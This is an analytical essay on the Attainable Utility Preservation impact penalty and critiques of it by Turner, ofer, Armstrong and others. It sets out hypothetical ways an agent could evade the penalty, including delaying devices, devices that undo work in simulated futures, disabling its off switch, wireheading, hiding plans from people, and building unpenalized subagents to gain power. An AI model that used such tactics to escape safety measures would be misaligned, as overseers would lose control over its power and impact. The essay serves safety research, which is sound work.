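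Each comparison begins with the course of events on which the previous one ended. Let Vₖ be the attainable value of one goal after the first k actions of the plan, followed by null actions until the plan is over. For a plan of n actions, the penalties for that goal add up to

|V₁ − V₀| + |V₂ − V₁| + … + |Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁|

If the designer merges the first two actions into one, the single term |V₂ − V₀| replaces the first two terms. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct way, gives

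|V₂ − V₀| ≤ |V₁ − V₀| + |V₂ − V₁|

The same holds for every goal and every pair of neighbouring actions, so dividing actions more finely never lowers the summed penalty. Turner used this argument against the worry that almost any granularity would make the penalty too lenient.

If an attainable value moves from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.6, the penalty is 0.1 when the plan is treated as one action and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 when it is treated as two. If the value rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.6, the penalty is 0.1 either way. Dividing a plan more finely therefore raises the total only when the value changes direction. Small reversals can add up without limit. For example, if a robot paces past its charging dock and changes an attainable value by 0.01 a thousand times, alternating up and down, it accumulates a penalty of 10 even though it ends where it began.

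The argument covers only some of the effects of granularity. Turner keeps the agent's actual actions fine-grained and varies only the intervals at which he calculates the penalty, so the attainable values stay the same. A robot that had only the coarse action "go to the shop and buy food" could not stop halfway or turn off towards the library. Changing the action set changes the attainable values, so this robot's penalty could be higher or lower than that of a robot with small movements.

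Coarse actions can also hide danger. One commenter imagined an agent that submits three actions at a time and then receives all three observations, so that five possible actions become 125 combinations. If the first action sharply reduces what the agent can achieve and the third restores it, the combination has almost no penalty. For example, a value that goes from 0.5 to 0.1, then to 0.9 and back to 0.5 adds 1.6 to the penalty if each step is checked separately, but nothing if the three steps are checked as one action. The commenter concluded that any argument for AUP's safety that does not mention the size of the action set must have a gap.

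Turner replied that the penalty is meant to follow the whole path, that coarse steps approximate the path badly, and that people probably think about real actions finely enough to avoid the problem. He also said he had not yet claimed AUP would be safe for highly capable systems. He accepted that a safe penalty needs sufficiently small actions, but gave no way to tell when they are small enough.

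### The one-step version

The triangle argument works only if each comparison shares an endpoint with the next. The one-step comparison in *Conservative Agency* and in the SafeLife experiments does not guarantee this. For a plan of two actions, a₁ and a₂, its total for one goal is

|V(a₁) − V(∅)| + |V(a₁a₂) − V(a₁∅)|

where V(a₁∅) is the attainable value after taking a₁ and then waiting one step. If the designer treats the plan as one action that lasts two steps, the penalty is |V(a₁a₂) − V(∅∅)|. In a world that stays still while the agent waits, and without discounting, V(a₁∅) equals V(a₁) and V(∅∅) equals V(∅), so the triangle inequality applies. In a world that changes by itself, these values can differ, and finer division may lower the total.

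For example, suppose an agent has two steps in which it can disable its off switch, and the only auxiliary goal has a value of 1 if the agent stays on and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the agent disables the switch at the first step and waits at the second.

| Way of comparing | Penalty as one action | Penalty as two actions |
|---|---|---|
| One-step comparison | 1 | 0 |
| Waiting out the plan | 1 | 1 |

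When disabling the off switch is treated as a single two-step action, the penalty compares the agent staying on with the agent being off. Splitting it into two one-step actions removes the whole penalty. The first action is compared with waiting one step, after which the agent can still disable the switch, and the second is a null action, which has no penalty. This is why one-step AUP failed the Correction test.

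Very fine steps also make a learned penalty less accurate. As steps get shorter, the Q-values of all the actions in a state converge on the value of the state, because each action makes less difference. Suppose an agent's estimates are wrong by 0.01. If a change of 0.2 is spread evenly over ten steps, the agent can still detect the 0.02 change at each step. If it is spread over a thousand steps, the change at each step is only 0.0002, which is too small to detect. Because the penalty takes absolute values, errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Over the thousand steps, they could add about 10 to a penalty that should total 0.2, and the agent might stand still to avoid changes that are only errors in its estimates.

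### Plans that look worse halfway through

Some plans do little overall but would do great harm if the agent stopped in the middle. A robot surgeon, for example, must open the patient to remove an appendix. In an invented example, the attainable value of sending the patient home healthy is 0.8 if the robot does nothing, 0.1 if it opens the abdomen and then stops, and 0.9 after the complete operation. Treated as one action, the operation gets a penalty of 0.1. Divided into opening the patient and finishing the operation, it gets a total penalty of 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5.

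Turner listed this as an open problem, and it appeared in one of his early tests. An agent had to cross a dog's path to reach its goal without running the dog over. Crossing without stopping was harmless, but a null action in the middle would leave the agent standing in the dog's way. The agent therefore waited until near the end of its plan, when few null actions remained in the simulation. It reached the goal without hurting the dog, but it waited because of how the calculation filled the remaining steps, not because waiting was safer for the dog.

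The extra penalty serves Turner's aim of discouraging plans that would do harm if someone switched the agent off partway. Such harm is a real concern with a surgeon that might lose power after the first cut. But the calculation treats the interruption as certain. If the chance of a power failure is one in a thousand, the expected loss from it is 0.0007, while the penalty for opening the patient is 0.7.

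A designer could judge the whole plan once and penalize only the difference between its final outcome and the outcome of inaction. The penalty for the operation would then be 0.1 however finely the robot's movements were divided. Turner rejected this because the agent's judgement would be inconsistent over time. At the start, a plan that moves a value from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.6 would have a penalty of 0.1. If the agent started a new calculation after the first action, it would already have incurred a penalty of 0.2 and would face another 0.1. The method would also let the agent cancel a large effect with a later one, which step-by-step penalties were meant to prevent.

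In a later comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner tentatively reported a new form of the long-term penalty that seemed to converge on the same result however the designer divided the actions. He said it would stop fine division from increasing the penalty without limit, and might help where time has no natural steps. The one-step penalty in the published experiments still depends on how the actions are divided, as the off switch shows.

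### The action that sets the scale

A total of 0.3 has no meaning until the designer decides how much impact is acceptable. Turner's scale is the penalty for his reference action, making one paperclip. He calls this penalty ImpactUnit, and the agent recalculates it at every step. The agent's adjusted score for a plan is

u_A − Σₖ Penalty(aₖ) / (N · ImpactUnit)

where u_A is the task utility and N is the designer's budget. Since u_A is at most 1, the agent never chooses an action whose scaled penalty is larger than that. Turner would start with a small N and raise it until the agent became useful.

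Dividing actions more finely uses up the budget sooner, because the reference action remains a single action however finely the designer divides the others. With an ImpactUnit of 0.1 and a budget of 2, the plan that moves a value from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.6 has a scaled penalty of 0.5 as one action and 1.5 as two. The agent might carry out the plan as one action but would never carry it out as two.

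Past penalties also have to count. Turner considers a button that the agent expects to be worth pressing but that keeps failing. If the penalty total reset with each new plan, the agent would keep pressing the button because the penalty for each press would look acceptable. He therefore carries penalties forward until the end of an epoch, a long fixed period that might last a hundred years.

An agent could enlarge its allowance by making paperclip production more disruptive. To prevent this, Turner gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to raise ImpactUnit. He also suggests measuring fifty similar reference actions at each step and using the smallest value above zero that the agent has recorded so far. Because this minimum can never rise, a single unusual measurement at a hundredth of the normal value would make every later penalty count a hundred times as much.

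Choosing a reference action is harder for some agents, such as a chatbot, whose actions are pieces of text. The commenter who raised the combined actions argued that if the reference were a meaningless string, every meaningful string might count as too disruptive. The commenter also said that if the reference were an imitation of a person, the scale would occasionally become enormous, because people sometimes do things with very large effects. Turner answered that the designer could compensate through N, raising it further for the meaningless string and stopping earlier for the person. No fixed N helps if the reference impact sometimes jumps, but using the smallest recorded value does, because occasional large values don't raise the minimum.

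Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in the discussion of *Towards a New Impact Measure*. People might understand and accept the reference action but be slightly more likely to switch the agent off if it did anything else. The agent can achieve nothing once it is off, so even a small change in that probability affects every auxiliary goal. If ImpactUnit is 0.001 and an action raises the chance of shutdown by half a percentage point, attainable values near 1 fall by about 0.005, or five times the unit. With a budget of 1, the agent could not take the action, however harmless it was. Turner counted this sensitivity as an advantage because it would make the agent avoid anything people might disapprove of.

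### A device that delays the agent

Turner's full penalty makes two comparisons for each action and uses the larger result. The immediate penalty is based on what the agent could achieve right after the action, and the long-term penalty is based on what it could achieve after waiting until the plan ends. ImpactUnit uses the immediate penalty so that it reflects the energy a paperclip consumes.

A commenter called ofer described a way to cheat the immediate penalty. An agent discovers that it can seize control of its surroundings in 100 steps, and that control would be the best first move for every auxiliary goal. It builds a device that monitors it for the next 100 steps and delays it by one step at the end if it never took the null action. The agent now needs 101 steps to gain control, whether it works without a break and is delayed or pauses once and is not. At every step, working and pausing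 lead to the same result, so the immediate penalty is zero until the agent gains control.

In a variant, the device delays the agent only with probability p. If c is the usual penalty for one step towards control, the immediate penalties add up to

(100(1 − p) + p) · c

The first part comes from the 100 steps, each of which now brings control closer only when the device fails to act. The remaining p · c is the penalty for building the device, since it will probably delay every goal by one step. Without the device, the total penalty is 100c. With the device and p = 0.99, it is 1.99c. Dividing the work into finer steps makes c smaller, and with p close enough to 1 the total can become arbitrarily small. Finer actions were supposed to make the penalty stricter, but they lower the total for an agent that builds the device.

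Turner pointed out that the long-term penalty would still count the takeover, because it compares plans that end in long periods of waiting. In reply, ofer added another device. If the agent ever began to wait until the end of the epoch, this device would undo everything the agent had done since building it. The agent would never actually wait, so the device would undo its actions only in the hypothetical futures used to calculate the penalty.

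Turner objected that the clean-up would use energy and so change what the agent could achieve. In ofer's view, the device might make up for that by saving energy that people would otherwise waste. They did not settle whether such a device was possible. Turner's main answer was that a separate rule would stop the agent from building it.

### Intent verification

Turner's separate rule, intent verification, tests whether an action serves the agent's task. He reasoned that an agent working towards a goal should take only actions that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Building a device to fool the penalty wastes time and materials, so an agent that cared only about its task would not build one.

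The test needs the best expected task score that the agent could get by the end of the current epoch, at step T. For an action a after history h, this is

Q_T(h, a) = Σₒ p(o | h, a) · max_a′ Q_T(hao, a′)

Here o is an observation the agent might make after the action, p(o | h, a) is its probability according to the agent's model, and hao is the history with the action and observation added. The formula alternates averages and maxima, as attainable utility does, until step T, where the task utility of the complete history replaces the maximum. The formula omits the impact penalty, so it gives the action's value on the assumption that the agent will maximize its task without restraint from the next step on.

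For fine actions, Turner's rule is that any action other than ∅ receives a penalty of 1.01 unless

Q_T(h, a) > Q_T(h, ∅)

The agent will therefore never take an action that fails.

With coarse actions, an agent could buy food and set up a trick in a single action, and the purchase alone might be enough for that action to pass the check. Turner therefore suggests allowing only the null action and the action with the highest Q_T, or perhaps also actions with a Q_T close to the highest. The agent would follow the best unrestricted plan until that plan became too disruptive, and then stop.

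Turner had in mind several tactics for avoiding the penalty. In observational wireheading, the agent builds a device that controls its observations, so that every auxiliary goal looks as attainable as before while the agent pursues its task without limit. In *ex ante* offsetting, the agent arranges in advance to reduce a later penalty. For example, if it expects people to react strongly to its plan, it might arrange beforehand for them to react less. An agent can also delay its impact until after the epoch ends or beyond the horizon of the calculation, or conceal its actions from people whose reactions would add to the penalty. Turner does not include offsetting after the event, because each action adds a penalty of zero or more, so later actions cannot reduce the total.

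Turner conjectured that, with fine enough steps, each of these tactics would include at least one action that did not help the task. This is plausible for wireheading, since building the device takes time. It is less plausible for concealment, because if people would switch the agent off on discovering its plan, hiding the plan makes the task more attainable and so passes the test. The ordinary penalty for avoiding shutdown would then have to stop the agent.

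The test also sets no minimum for the improvement. Another commenter noted that an action could combine a little real help with something harmful, especially once the agent had used up its other ways of improving the result.

### Five steps to a paperclip

In ofer's view, the test would also stop useful work. He considered an agent at step 11 that needs five actions to make another paperclip. The formula assumes that an unrestricted paperclip maximizer takes over after the first action. If seizing control is the best way to make paperclips, the maximizer will abandon the unfinished paperclip and start seizing control instead. The first action then contributes nothing, so it fails the test.

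Suppose the epoch has 1,000 steps left and making a paperclip takes five steps. Seizing control takes 100 steps, after which the agent can make 50 paperclips per step. The task utility rises with the number of paperclips, so the table compares paperclip counts directly.

| Available plans | Action tested | Paperclips if taken now | Paperclips after ∅ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | First step of a paperclip | 200 | 199 | pass |
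| Make paperclips or seize control | First step of a paperclip | 44,950 | 44,950 | fail |
| Make paperclips or seize control | Fifth step of a paperclip | 44,951 | 44,950 | pass |
| Make paperclips or seize control | First step of seizing control | 45,000 | 44,950 | pass |

Giving the agent an action it should never use can change whether harmless work passes the check. When the agent can only make paperclips, waiting means it makes one fewer, so the first step of making one passes. When it can also seize control, starting a paperclip and waiting both delay the takeover by one step, so they are equally good and the first step fails. Steps two to four fail for the same reason. The fifth would pass because it finishes a paperclip, but the agent never gets that far. The first step towards seizing control passes easily.

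Intent verification therefore cannot make an agent safe by itself, although one commenter thought that it could and that AUP would then add little. In the example, the impact penalty has to block the takeover while the test blocks most of the paperclip work, and if both succeed, the agent does nothing.

Turner replied that making a paperclip now leads to more paperclips by the end of the epoch than doing nothing now. That is true in the first row of the table, but not in the second. He also thought catching too many harmless actions was a good problem to have, since stopping harmful ones was harder and the designer could relax the test afterwards.

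Even without the option of seizing control, the test can delay useful work. If 1,002 steps remain, the agent can make 200 paperclips whether it starts now or waits one step, so the first step fails the test. It has to wait until 1,000 steps remain. When a commenter asked whether the agent would always put off its plan until the last possible moment in a fully predictable world, Turner agreed that it would, but did not expect such worlds to be common. He is probably right, because even a small chance of a breakdown gives the agent a reason to start early, and the first step then passes the test.

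### Armstrong's objection to fine actions

Armstrong argued that the test could not distinguish a plan that is really low-impact from one that only evades the penalty. He said that any plan that falls short of the best possible task score will, if divided finely enough, include individual actions that reduce the score. This is also true of a plan that releases a subagent to escape the penalty, so the test would reject both.

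The robot with the vase illustrates his argument. Its target is four squares to the right, with the vase in between. If the robot moves up one square to go around the vase, it needs at least five more moves, so it arrives after six steps. Under the formula, a robot that waits one step then goes straight through the vase and arrives after five steps in total. Moving up therefore scores lower than waiting if earlier arrival is better, and no higher if any arrival before the end of the epoch counts equally. It fails the check in both cases and receives a penalty of 1.01. Intent verification thus forbids the detour that impact penalties are supposed to encourage.

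The rule for coarse actions has the same difficulty. With the rewards from the original example, going through the vase earns 10 and going around it earns 9, so an agent that may take only the best action or none cannot go around. It can if the designer also allows actions within 1 point of the best. But the agent would then also be allowed to build a device that bypasses the penalty, losing half a point, and take the short route for a total of 9.5.

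Turner answered that each action only has to beat doing nothing, not the best possible plan, and that many imperfect actions do. Making one paperclip is better than making none, and a robot that avoids crushing a baby may also avoid being switched off. Armstrong replied that if crushing the baby would lead to shutdown, not crushing it was the best action anyway. He then described a machine that prompts the agent for the number of paperclips to make. When the agent enters one, the machine prompts it to confirm that it wants no more, and confirming is a poor choice for an agent that wants paperclips. He compared this with a machine that prompts the agent to confirm that it does not want help in escaping the penalty.

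Whether confirming an order for one paperclip passes the test depends on what counts as doing nothing. Confirming is better than never answering, so Turner's answer would work if the test compared acting with permanent inaction. But his formula compares acting with waiting one step and then acting as well as possible. If the machine accepts only one order and the agent can still change it, waiting leaves a million paperclips attainable and confirming leaves one, so the confirmation fails.

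Turner maintained that there should be gentle plans in which every action passes the check, though he called the extent of this an open question. Such plans exist for some tasks, including the one in the first row of the paperclip table, but not for all. The exceptions include tasks where the safe way is longer than the dangerous one. He also conceded that the version for coarse actions did not make much sense when a single action could be as large as taking over the world.

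### Strictness and usefulness

These cases reflected a disagreement between Turner and ofer about which part of the problem is hard. Turner believed the hard part was finding a test that stops harmful behaviour. To explain his doubts, ofer described a filter that draws a random number between 0 and 1 and allows an action only if the number exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 1, the filter stops every harmful action. Lowering the threshold lets more actions through but never makes the filter useful, because it allows harmful and harmless actions at the same rate. Turner called the comparison a straw man, and ofer apologized and said he was not equating the two filters.

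Shah defended the reasoning, arguing that the random filter proves a measure can stop everything harmful even when all the difficulty lies in making it lenient enough. People knew more about AUP than about an arbitrary filter, but he did not find it obvious that AUP could allow useful work without also allowing harm. In the discussion of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he had observed that a constant penalty of 1.01 would meet every requirement on Turner's list except being based on a natural concept. He thought it hard for a measure to be free of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do something useful.

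Turner thought the agent could apparently do every task in at least one way. He suggested, in what he called speculation, that a designer might follow the best unrestricted plan for its first few steps, stop before anything dangerous was complete, and repeat those steps. But ofer replied that if the plan began with an attempt to seize control, it would have no useful first steps to repeat.

A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* described a pattern in these exchanges. Someone would raise a strange case, Turner would point to another part of the design that handled it, and the critic would say that the other part did not capture the underlying idea. Turner would then ask for a case in which something bad happened. The commenter wanted an argument that covered all possible cases, because failing to think of a bad one was weak evidence that none existed. The paperclip and vase examples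 give this view some support. The test catches the known tricks because they waste time, but careful behaviour often takes time too.

### What later versions kept

The published versions of AUP, in *Conservative Agency* and the SafeLife paper, do not include intent verification or any other test of an action beyond the penalty. When a commenter on that work described an agent that could trick the penalty, Turner referred him to the longer essay for intent verification and said he still thought the attainable utility measure was correct. He blamed the trick on how the agent was built, including its imagined courses of events and its fixed channels for acting and observing. He did not say why the paper left the test out.

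The test was unnecessary in the experiments because a gridworld agent with four moves and a null action cannot build a delaying device or control its own observations. The results therefore cannot show whether AUP would work without the test for an agent that could do these things.

Turner's later thinking also fits poorly with intent verification. In his own review of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he proposed penalizing an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. Intent verification requires every action to make that goal more attainable than waiting would. An action that prepares for later progress would have to raise the attainable task value to pass, and the newer proposal would then penalize the agent for that increase.

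## Agents that limit their own actions or build other agents

The delaying device in ofer's example lowered the penalty by slowing the agent in certain futures. An agent can also lower the penalty by giving up some of its own future actions, and may not need a device to do so. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) gives the example of a robot on a grid that stops itself from turning.

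The task gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. A winding corridor leads there in 28 steps, and a straight corridor leads there in nine but passes a red button. The penalty tracks a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot that lingers near the red button has a small chance of escaping into the real world. A one-way door just before the blue button stops a robot that has gone through from walking straight back.

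Suppose γ is 0.9, the penalty weight is 1, the baseline is inaction since the start, and the penalty counts only gains. The robot starts eight steps from the red button and would stay at that distance if it did nothing, so the baseline value of the red goal is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. At a distance of n steps, with n below 8, the penalty is 0.9ⁿ − 0.43. If the red button is beside the seventh square of the straight corridor, the penalties on that route add up to about 2.06, while reaching the blue button that way is worth only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The robot therefore takes the winding corridor, where it never comes within eight steps of the red button, and earns 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05.

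Now suppose the robot can block itself from turning while it walks, and that this takes no time. Once it does, it can no longer reach the red button from the corridor, because the button is to one side. The value of the red goal never rises above 0.43, so the robot walks down the straight corridor without penalty and earns 0.39. An unrestricted robot would be penalized 2.06 for crossing the same squares.

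Armstrong argues that because designers define the penalty by the agent's possible future actions, the agent can evade it by restricting those actions. The argument assumes that the penalty depends on the best score the agent could get from its future actions, that the agent can take some of those actions away from itself, that it can do this while keeping its own task possible, and that the penalty does not respond to the outcome of the task in any other way. If all four assumptions hold, the penalty can stay low while the outcome is as large as before. The penalty then enforces only a weaker rule, under which the robot must not step on the red button but no longer has to stay unable to do so.

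Blocking all turns would not work if the penalty counted any change, because a robot that could not reach the red button would have a red-goal value of 0 and would receive a penalty of 0.43 at every step. In Armstrong's earlier example, the robot avoided this by blocking one direction for exactly twelve turns, which kept the red button equally far away in time. Few restrictions on a robot's own legs can be tuned so precisely. An agent gets much finer control by building a subagent, a separate machine that it sets going.

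### Building a subagent under the stepwise baseline

Armstrong's robot can speak and can handle objects in the eight squares around it, where there are three parts of another robot. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the null action never incurs a penalty. Building the subagent can incur a penalty, but once it is running, the first robot can take the null action forever without further penalty, whatever the subagent does.

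The robot builds the subagent without leaving its square, so its distance from the red button does not change. It first programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction, and only afterward attaches the legs and switches it on. At each step, the robot's quickest way to get the red goal is still to walk to the button itself, because the two idle turns keep the subagent from getting in the robot's way or arriving first. Working on the subagent therefore leaves the red goal as attainable as waiting would, so the penalty for every step of construction is zero.

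In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong extends the result to every impact measure that uses the stepwise inaction baseline, including the "twenty billion questions" measure. Once a subagent is running, the baseline includes it, so its later effects count as what would have happened anyway.

Inaction rollouts close part of this gap. A rollout that begins when the robot switches the subagent on simulates what the subagent will do while the robot waits. Because the robot then actually waits, the simulated future matches the real one, and the subagent cannot behave well only in the simulation. From that moment, the comparison works like an inaction baseline. Lindner and colleagues suggested, for other reasons, a rollout of the agent's actual policy, which has the same effect.

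The protection fails if the rollouts use some other policy π₀, such as a default that designers consider safe. The robot can then program the subagent to preserve the robot's ability to reach the red button as long as the robot follows π₀, and to act without restriction once the robot deviates. The subagent looks harmless in the rollouts because the robot follows π₀ there. In reality the robot takes null actions, so the restriction ends as soon as π₀ would have taken a different action. A designer who replaces the null action with a safer default therefore has to use that default in both the baseline and the rollouts.

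### What the inaction baseline still forbids

With the inaction baseline and a penalty on gains only, the subagent can use the straight corridor. When the subagent is one move from the red button, the first robot is still eight steps away. The penalty remains zero because it depends on what the first robot could achieve. The table compares the robot's plans, assuming that building the subagent takes five turns.

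| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk down the straight corridor | 0.39 | 2.06 | −1.67 |
| Take the winding corridor | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Block turning, then walk down the straight corridor | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Build a subagent and send it down the straight corridor | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |

Building the subagent is better than taking the winding corridor if building it takes fewer than 19 turns. Armstrong then removes the one-way door, so that the end of the winding corridor is also close to the red button. If the two buttons are three steps apart, the robot now incurs a penalty of about 0.83 over the last five steps of that route. Every route it could walk then has a penalty, but sending a subagent still has none.

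This works only if the robot gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent beside the red button would obey when the robot shouted "go south!", the robot could achieve the red goal in one turn. The value of the goal would rise to 0.9 and the penalty to 0.47. An obedient subagent is in effect part of the robot's own action set, and it would have to take the winding corridor too.

Armstrong argues that a designer who wants to add the subagent's abilities to the calculation needs a way to recognize subagents and specify their alternatives. The robot could get the same result by rolling a boulder down the corridor, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to go south. A subagent with fixed programming cannot turn any more than the boulder can, since both follow the laws of physics.

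The subagent is still not completely free. Suppose the red button lies in the straight corridor, so that any robot taking the corridor must step on it. If the subagent sets off that way, the first robot can achieve the red goal just by waiting. The goal's value rises towards 1 as the subagent approaches the button, and the first robot receives a penalty at each step. To avoid this penalty, the subagent has to go the long way round.

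Armstrong shows how narrow this restriction is by changing the goal so that the red button counts only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now go straight across if it pauses on the button for one extra turn. The first robot cannot do the same, because its penalty is calculated as if it would do whatever was best for the red goal, which would mean leaving after one turn. So the first robot must not become more able to achieve the goal, while the subagent only has to avoid achieving it. Armstrong compares this to replacing AUP with the twenty billion questions. In a separate post he adds that a subagent could become very powerful before any of the auxiliary goals registered it, unless those goals are as sensitive to an AI's expansion as the variables in the twenty billion questions were meant to be.

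### Penalties on losing ability

A penalty on losses is harder to evade. Armstrong moves the red button to a side branch of the winding corridor, 15 steps from the start, so the baseline value of the red goal is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. He also leaves the subagent without legs, so the robot has to give up its own legs. If the subagent is independent, the robot can then no longer reach the red button or get anyone else to go there. The value of the red goal drops to zero, and the penalty is about 0.21 at every step.

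The subagent might prevent this by going to the red button within 15 turns. There is no penalty on the way, because the goal is becoming more attainable and the measure doesn't count gains. But the button gives its reward only once. Once the subagent presses it, nobody can achieve the goal again, and the penalties begin. The robot can avoid them only by building a subagent that obeys it. It can then send the subagent to the blue button without penalty, because it could have sent it to the red one instead. Together, the two robots keep the ability that the penalty was supposed to protect.

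If the penalty counts any change, the robots have to satisfy both conditions. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in his pocket by spending it, while holding on to a bank card so he could always withdraw more. In the grid with the red button eight steps away, the robot can give the subagent its legs if the subagent stays within eight steps of the red button and, when ordered to go there, does so in exactly eight turns. If the order comes when it is three steps away, it waits five turns first. The value of the red goal stays at 0.43 throughout, and the subagent is free to visit the blue button.

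### The condition behind the examples

Armstrong states the general result for what he calls indexical measures, which are measures defined by one particular agent's abilities. Let v(s, π, ρ) be the expected score on an auxiliary goal from state s if the agent follows policy π and the subagent follows policy ρ. Let σ(π) be the policy that the subagent's program selects when the agent follows π. The agent's excess power over the baseline b is

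P_A = max_π v(s′, π, σ(π)) − V(b)

The excess power of the pair is what they could achieve if both of them worked for the goal:

P_pair = max_π,ρ v(s′, π, ρ) − V(b)

P_pair is never smaller than P_A, because its maximum covers every combination in the first formula and others besides.

A penalty on losses is max(−P, 0), which never increases as P rises. Since P_pair is at least P_A, the pair's loss is at most the agent's, so a penalty that keeps the agent's loss small also keeps the pair's small. A penalty on gains is max(P, 0), which never decreases as P rises, so the agent's gain can be zero while the pair's is large. For example, with the subagent beside the red button, P_A is 0 and P_pair is 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47.

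One limit on gains survives. Let π\* be the policy the agent actually follows. Since P_A uses the best policy for the goal,

v(s′, π\*, σ(π\*)) − V(b) ≤ P_A

If P_A is small, the pair will not score much more on the goal than the baseline value, even if they are able to. A penalty on any change is the sum of the one-sided penalties on losing and gaining ability, so it places the full limit on losing ability but only this weaker limit on gaining it.

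The posts conclude that, with the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, a subagent can neutralize every kind of penalty. With the inaction baseline, it mostly neutralizes penalties on gains but does not neutralize penalties on losses or measures that ignore the agent's abilities. For the inaction baseline, Armstrong also thinks an agent could build a suitable subagent under twenty billion questions and relative reachability, but that this would not neutralize either penalty. Under AUP, he thinks the agent could probably build one, and that this would mostly neutralize the penalty. He remarks that the reverse would have been better for low impact, with subagents unable to make the agent stronger.

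Subagents undermine AUP more than relative reachability because the two penalties have different purposes. Relative reachability is meant to keep the agent from closing off states of the world. If a subagent smashes a vase beyond repair, the first agent can no longer reach any state with the vase intact, so it is still penalized. AUP is also meant to keep the agent from becoming powerful, and a subagent defeats that purpose. Formally, the difference comes from whether the measure counts losses or gains, not whether it tracks states or goals. A commenter made the same point, adding that relative reachability is meant to keep the agent's power high and AUP is meant to keep it low.

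The safer options in these results have other problems, so a designer cannot simply switch to them. Counting only losses can let an agent disable its off switch, and the inaction baseline encourages offsetting. The usual remedies are to count gains as well and to use the stepwise baseline, but both make the penalty easier for a subagent to evade.

### Whether an agent could build such a subagent

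Armstrong's grid is convenient for the robot, since the parts lie next to it and building uses up nothing of value. He says this is the part of his argument most open to criticism. He expects the method to work more widely because nobody has proved it impossible, so a superintelligent agent should usually find a way. That is weak evidence, but he also has a more specific argument.

The penalty in *Conservative Agency* compares the Q-values of acting and waiting for each auxiliary goal. Suppose the agent can build a subagent in one action, and the subagent can see the agent's policy. The subagent is programmed to dismantle itself if the agent switches to maximizing an auxiliary goal on the next turn, and otherwise to pursue the task. The Q-value of building is calculated as if the agent maximizes the auxiliary goal from the next turn on, in which case the subagent dismantles itself. Building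 therefore has the same Q-value as waiting, and the penalty is zero.

Instead of taking itself apart, the subagent can help or hinder the agent just enough to keep the expected value of an auxiliary goal the same as after waiting. Suppose the goal is worth 0.43 after waiting, and the subagent could raise this to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2. If it helps with probability 0.575 and hinders otherwise, the expected value is again 0.43. A long list of auxiliary goals does not make this much harder, because the subagent can see which goal the agent is pursuing and has to match only one value at a time.

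A commenter objected that this is circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on which action is best for the auxiliary goal, and which action is best depends on how the subagent will behave. The same commenter said that reading the agent's mind breaks the usual assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. Armstrong answered by making the signal physical, so that the subagent does not have to work out what the first robot wants. If the subagent gets out of the way whenever the first robot starts to move, then walking to the red button is the best way to reach it, and any other action shows that the robot is not trying to reach it.

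The first example in the series, in Armstrong's post *Appendix*, shows what an agent might gain from this. A robot has to walk down a very long corridor to a blue button. Alcoves line the wall, and entering one permanently enables the robot to teleport. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. If the red button gives a reward of 1, the goal is initially worth 0.9³, or 0.73, because the robot needs two moves to reach the nearest alcove and one more to teleport. The goal would be worth 0.81 one move closer to the alcove and 0.66 one move further away. If the red button's reward is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor so that it is always two moves from an alcove.

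If the robot can build a subagent, it does so where it stands and takes the null action from then on. The subagent enters an alcove and teleports to the blue button. This strategy is better whenever walking would take at least three turns longer than building. If any change is penalized, the subagent can avoid the penalty by crippling the robot but committing to teleport it to the red button if it asks, which it never does.

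Turner accepted the argument but pointed out that it implicitly enlarges the action set. The robot can give orders to another machine and write any program into it, including programs that depend on everything that has happened so far. Armstrong replied that these abilities were part of handling nearby objects, but agreed that they were worth stating. The agents in the published gridworld and SafeLife experiments had neither ability.

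One commenter proposed an auxiliary goal that would penalize an agent for building a subagent. The goal is to reach any state other than the one before the subagent existed. If nothing changes without the subagent, a rollout without it never leaves that state, while a rollout with it does, so building it would incur a penalty. Armstrong raised two objections in a comment. The first is that the proposal requires a general way to identify subagents, which he suspects is impossible. The second is that the penalty for building would have to exceed the total penalty for not building, because an ordinary agent is penalized at almost every useful step, while an agent with a subagent isn't penalized after the first few. The commenter answered that the designer only needs to recognize the starting state. That is true in a small grid, but it doesn't address the second objection.

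The other objection came from Flo, who summarized the post for a newsletter on AI alignment. If an agent can build subagents, its attainable utility may depend mostly on which ones it could still build. If a machine that pursues one auxiliary goal takes less material than a general one, building the general one might use up the material for many simple ones. Most auxiliary goals would then become harder to achieve, and the penalty would reflect that. Armstrong replied that one capable subagent could build any others that were needed. This helps only if the subagent would build them for the agent when asked and could obtain more material. If materials are scarce, Flo's objection seems right at the time the agent builds the subagent.

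### Turner's revision of 2020

Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power the main remaining challenge in impact measurement. He compared it to an agent tampering with its reward signal, which he regarded as a design flaw rather than a failure to specify human values. Later in 2020 he published a revised penalty, starting from the example of an AUP agent whose only auxiliary goal was to remain switched on. He wrote that this agent could build a machine that checks whether the agent is trying to survive and, if so, limits its chance of survival to what it was originally. The agent could then become far better at its task without any change in the penalty.

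His main change was to use the agent's own task reward R as the auxiliary goal. He argued that an agent gains power to do better on R, so penalizing increases in its ability to maximize R removes the motive. A machine that held the attainable value of R constant would also hinder the agent's own task. Since the penalty is never negative, the agent can attain no more after the penalty than it can on R alone.

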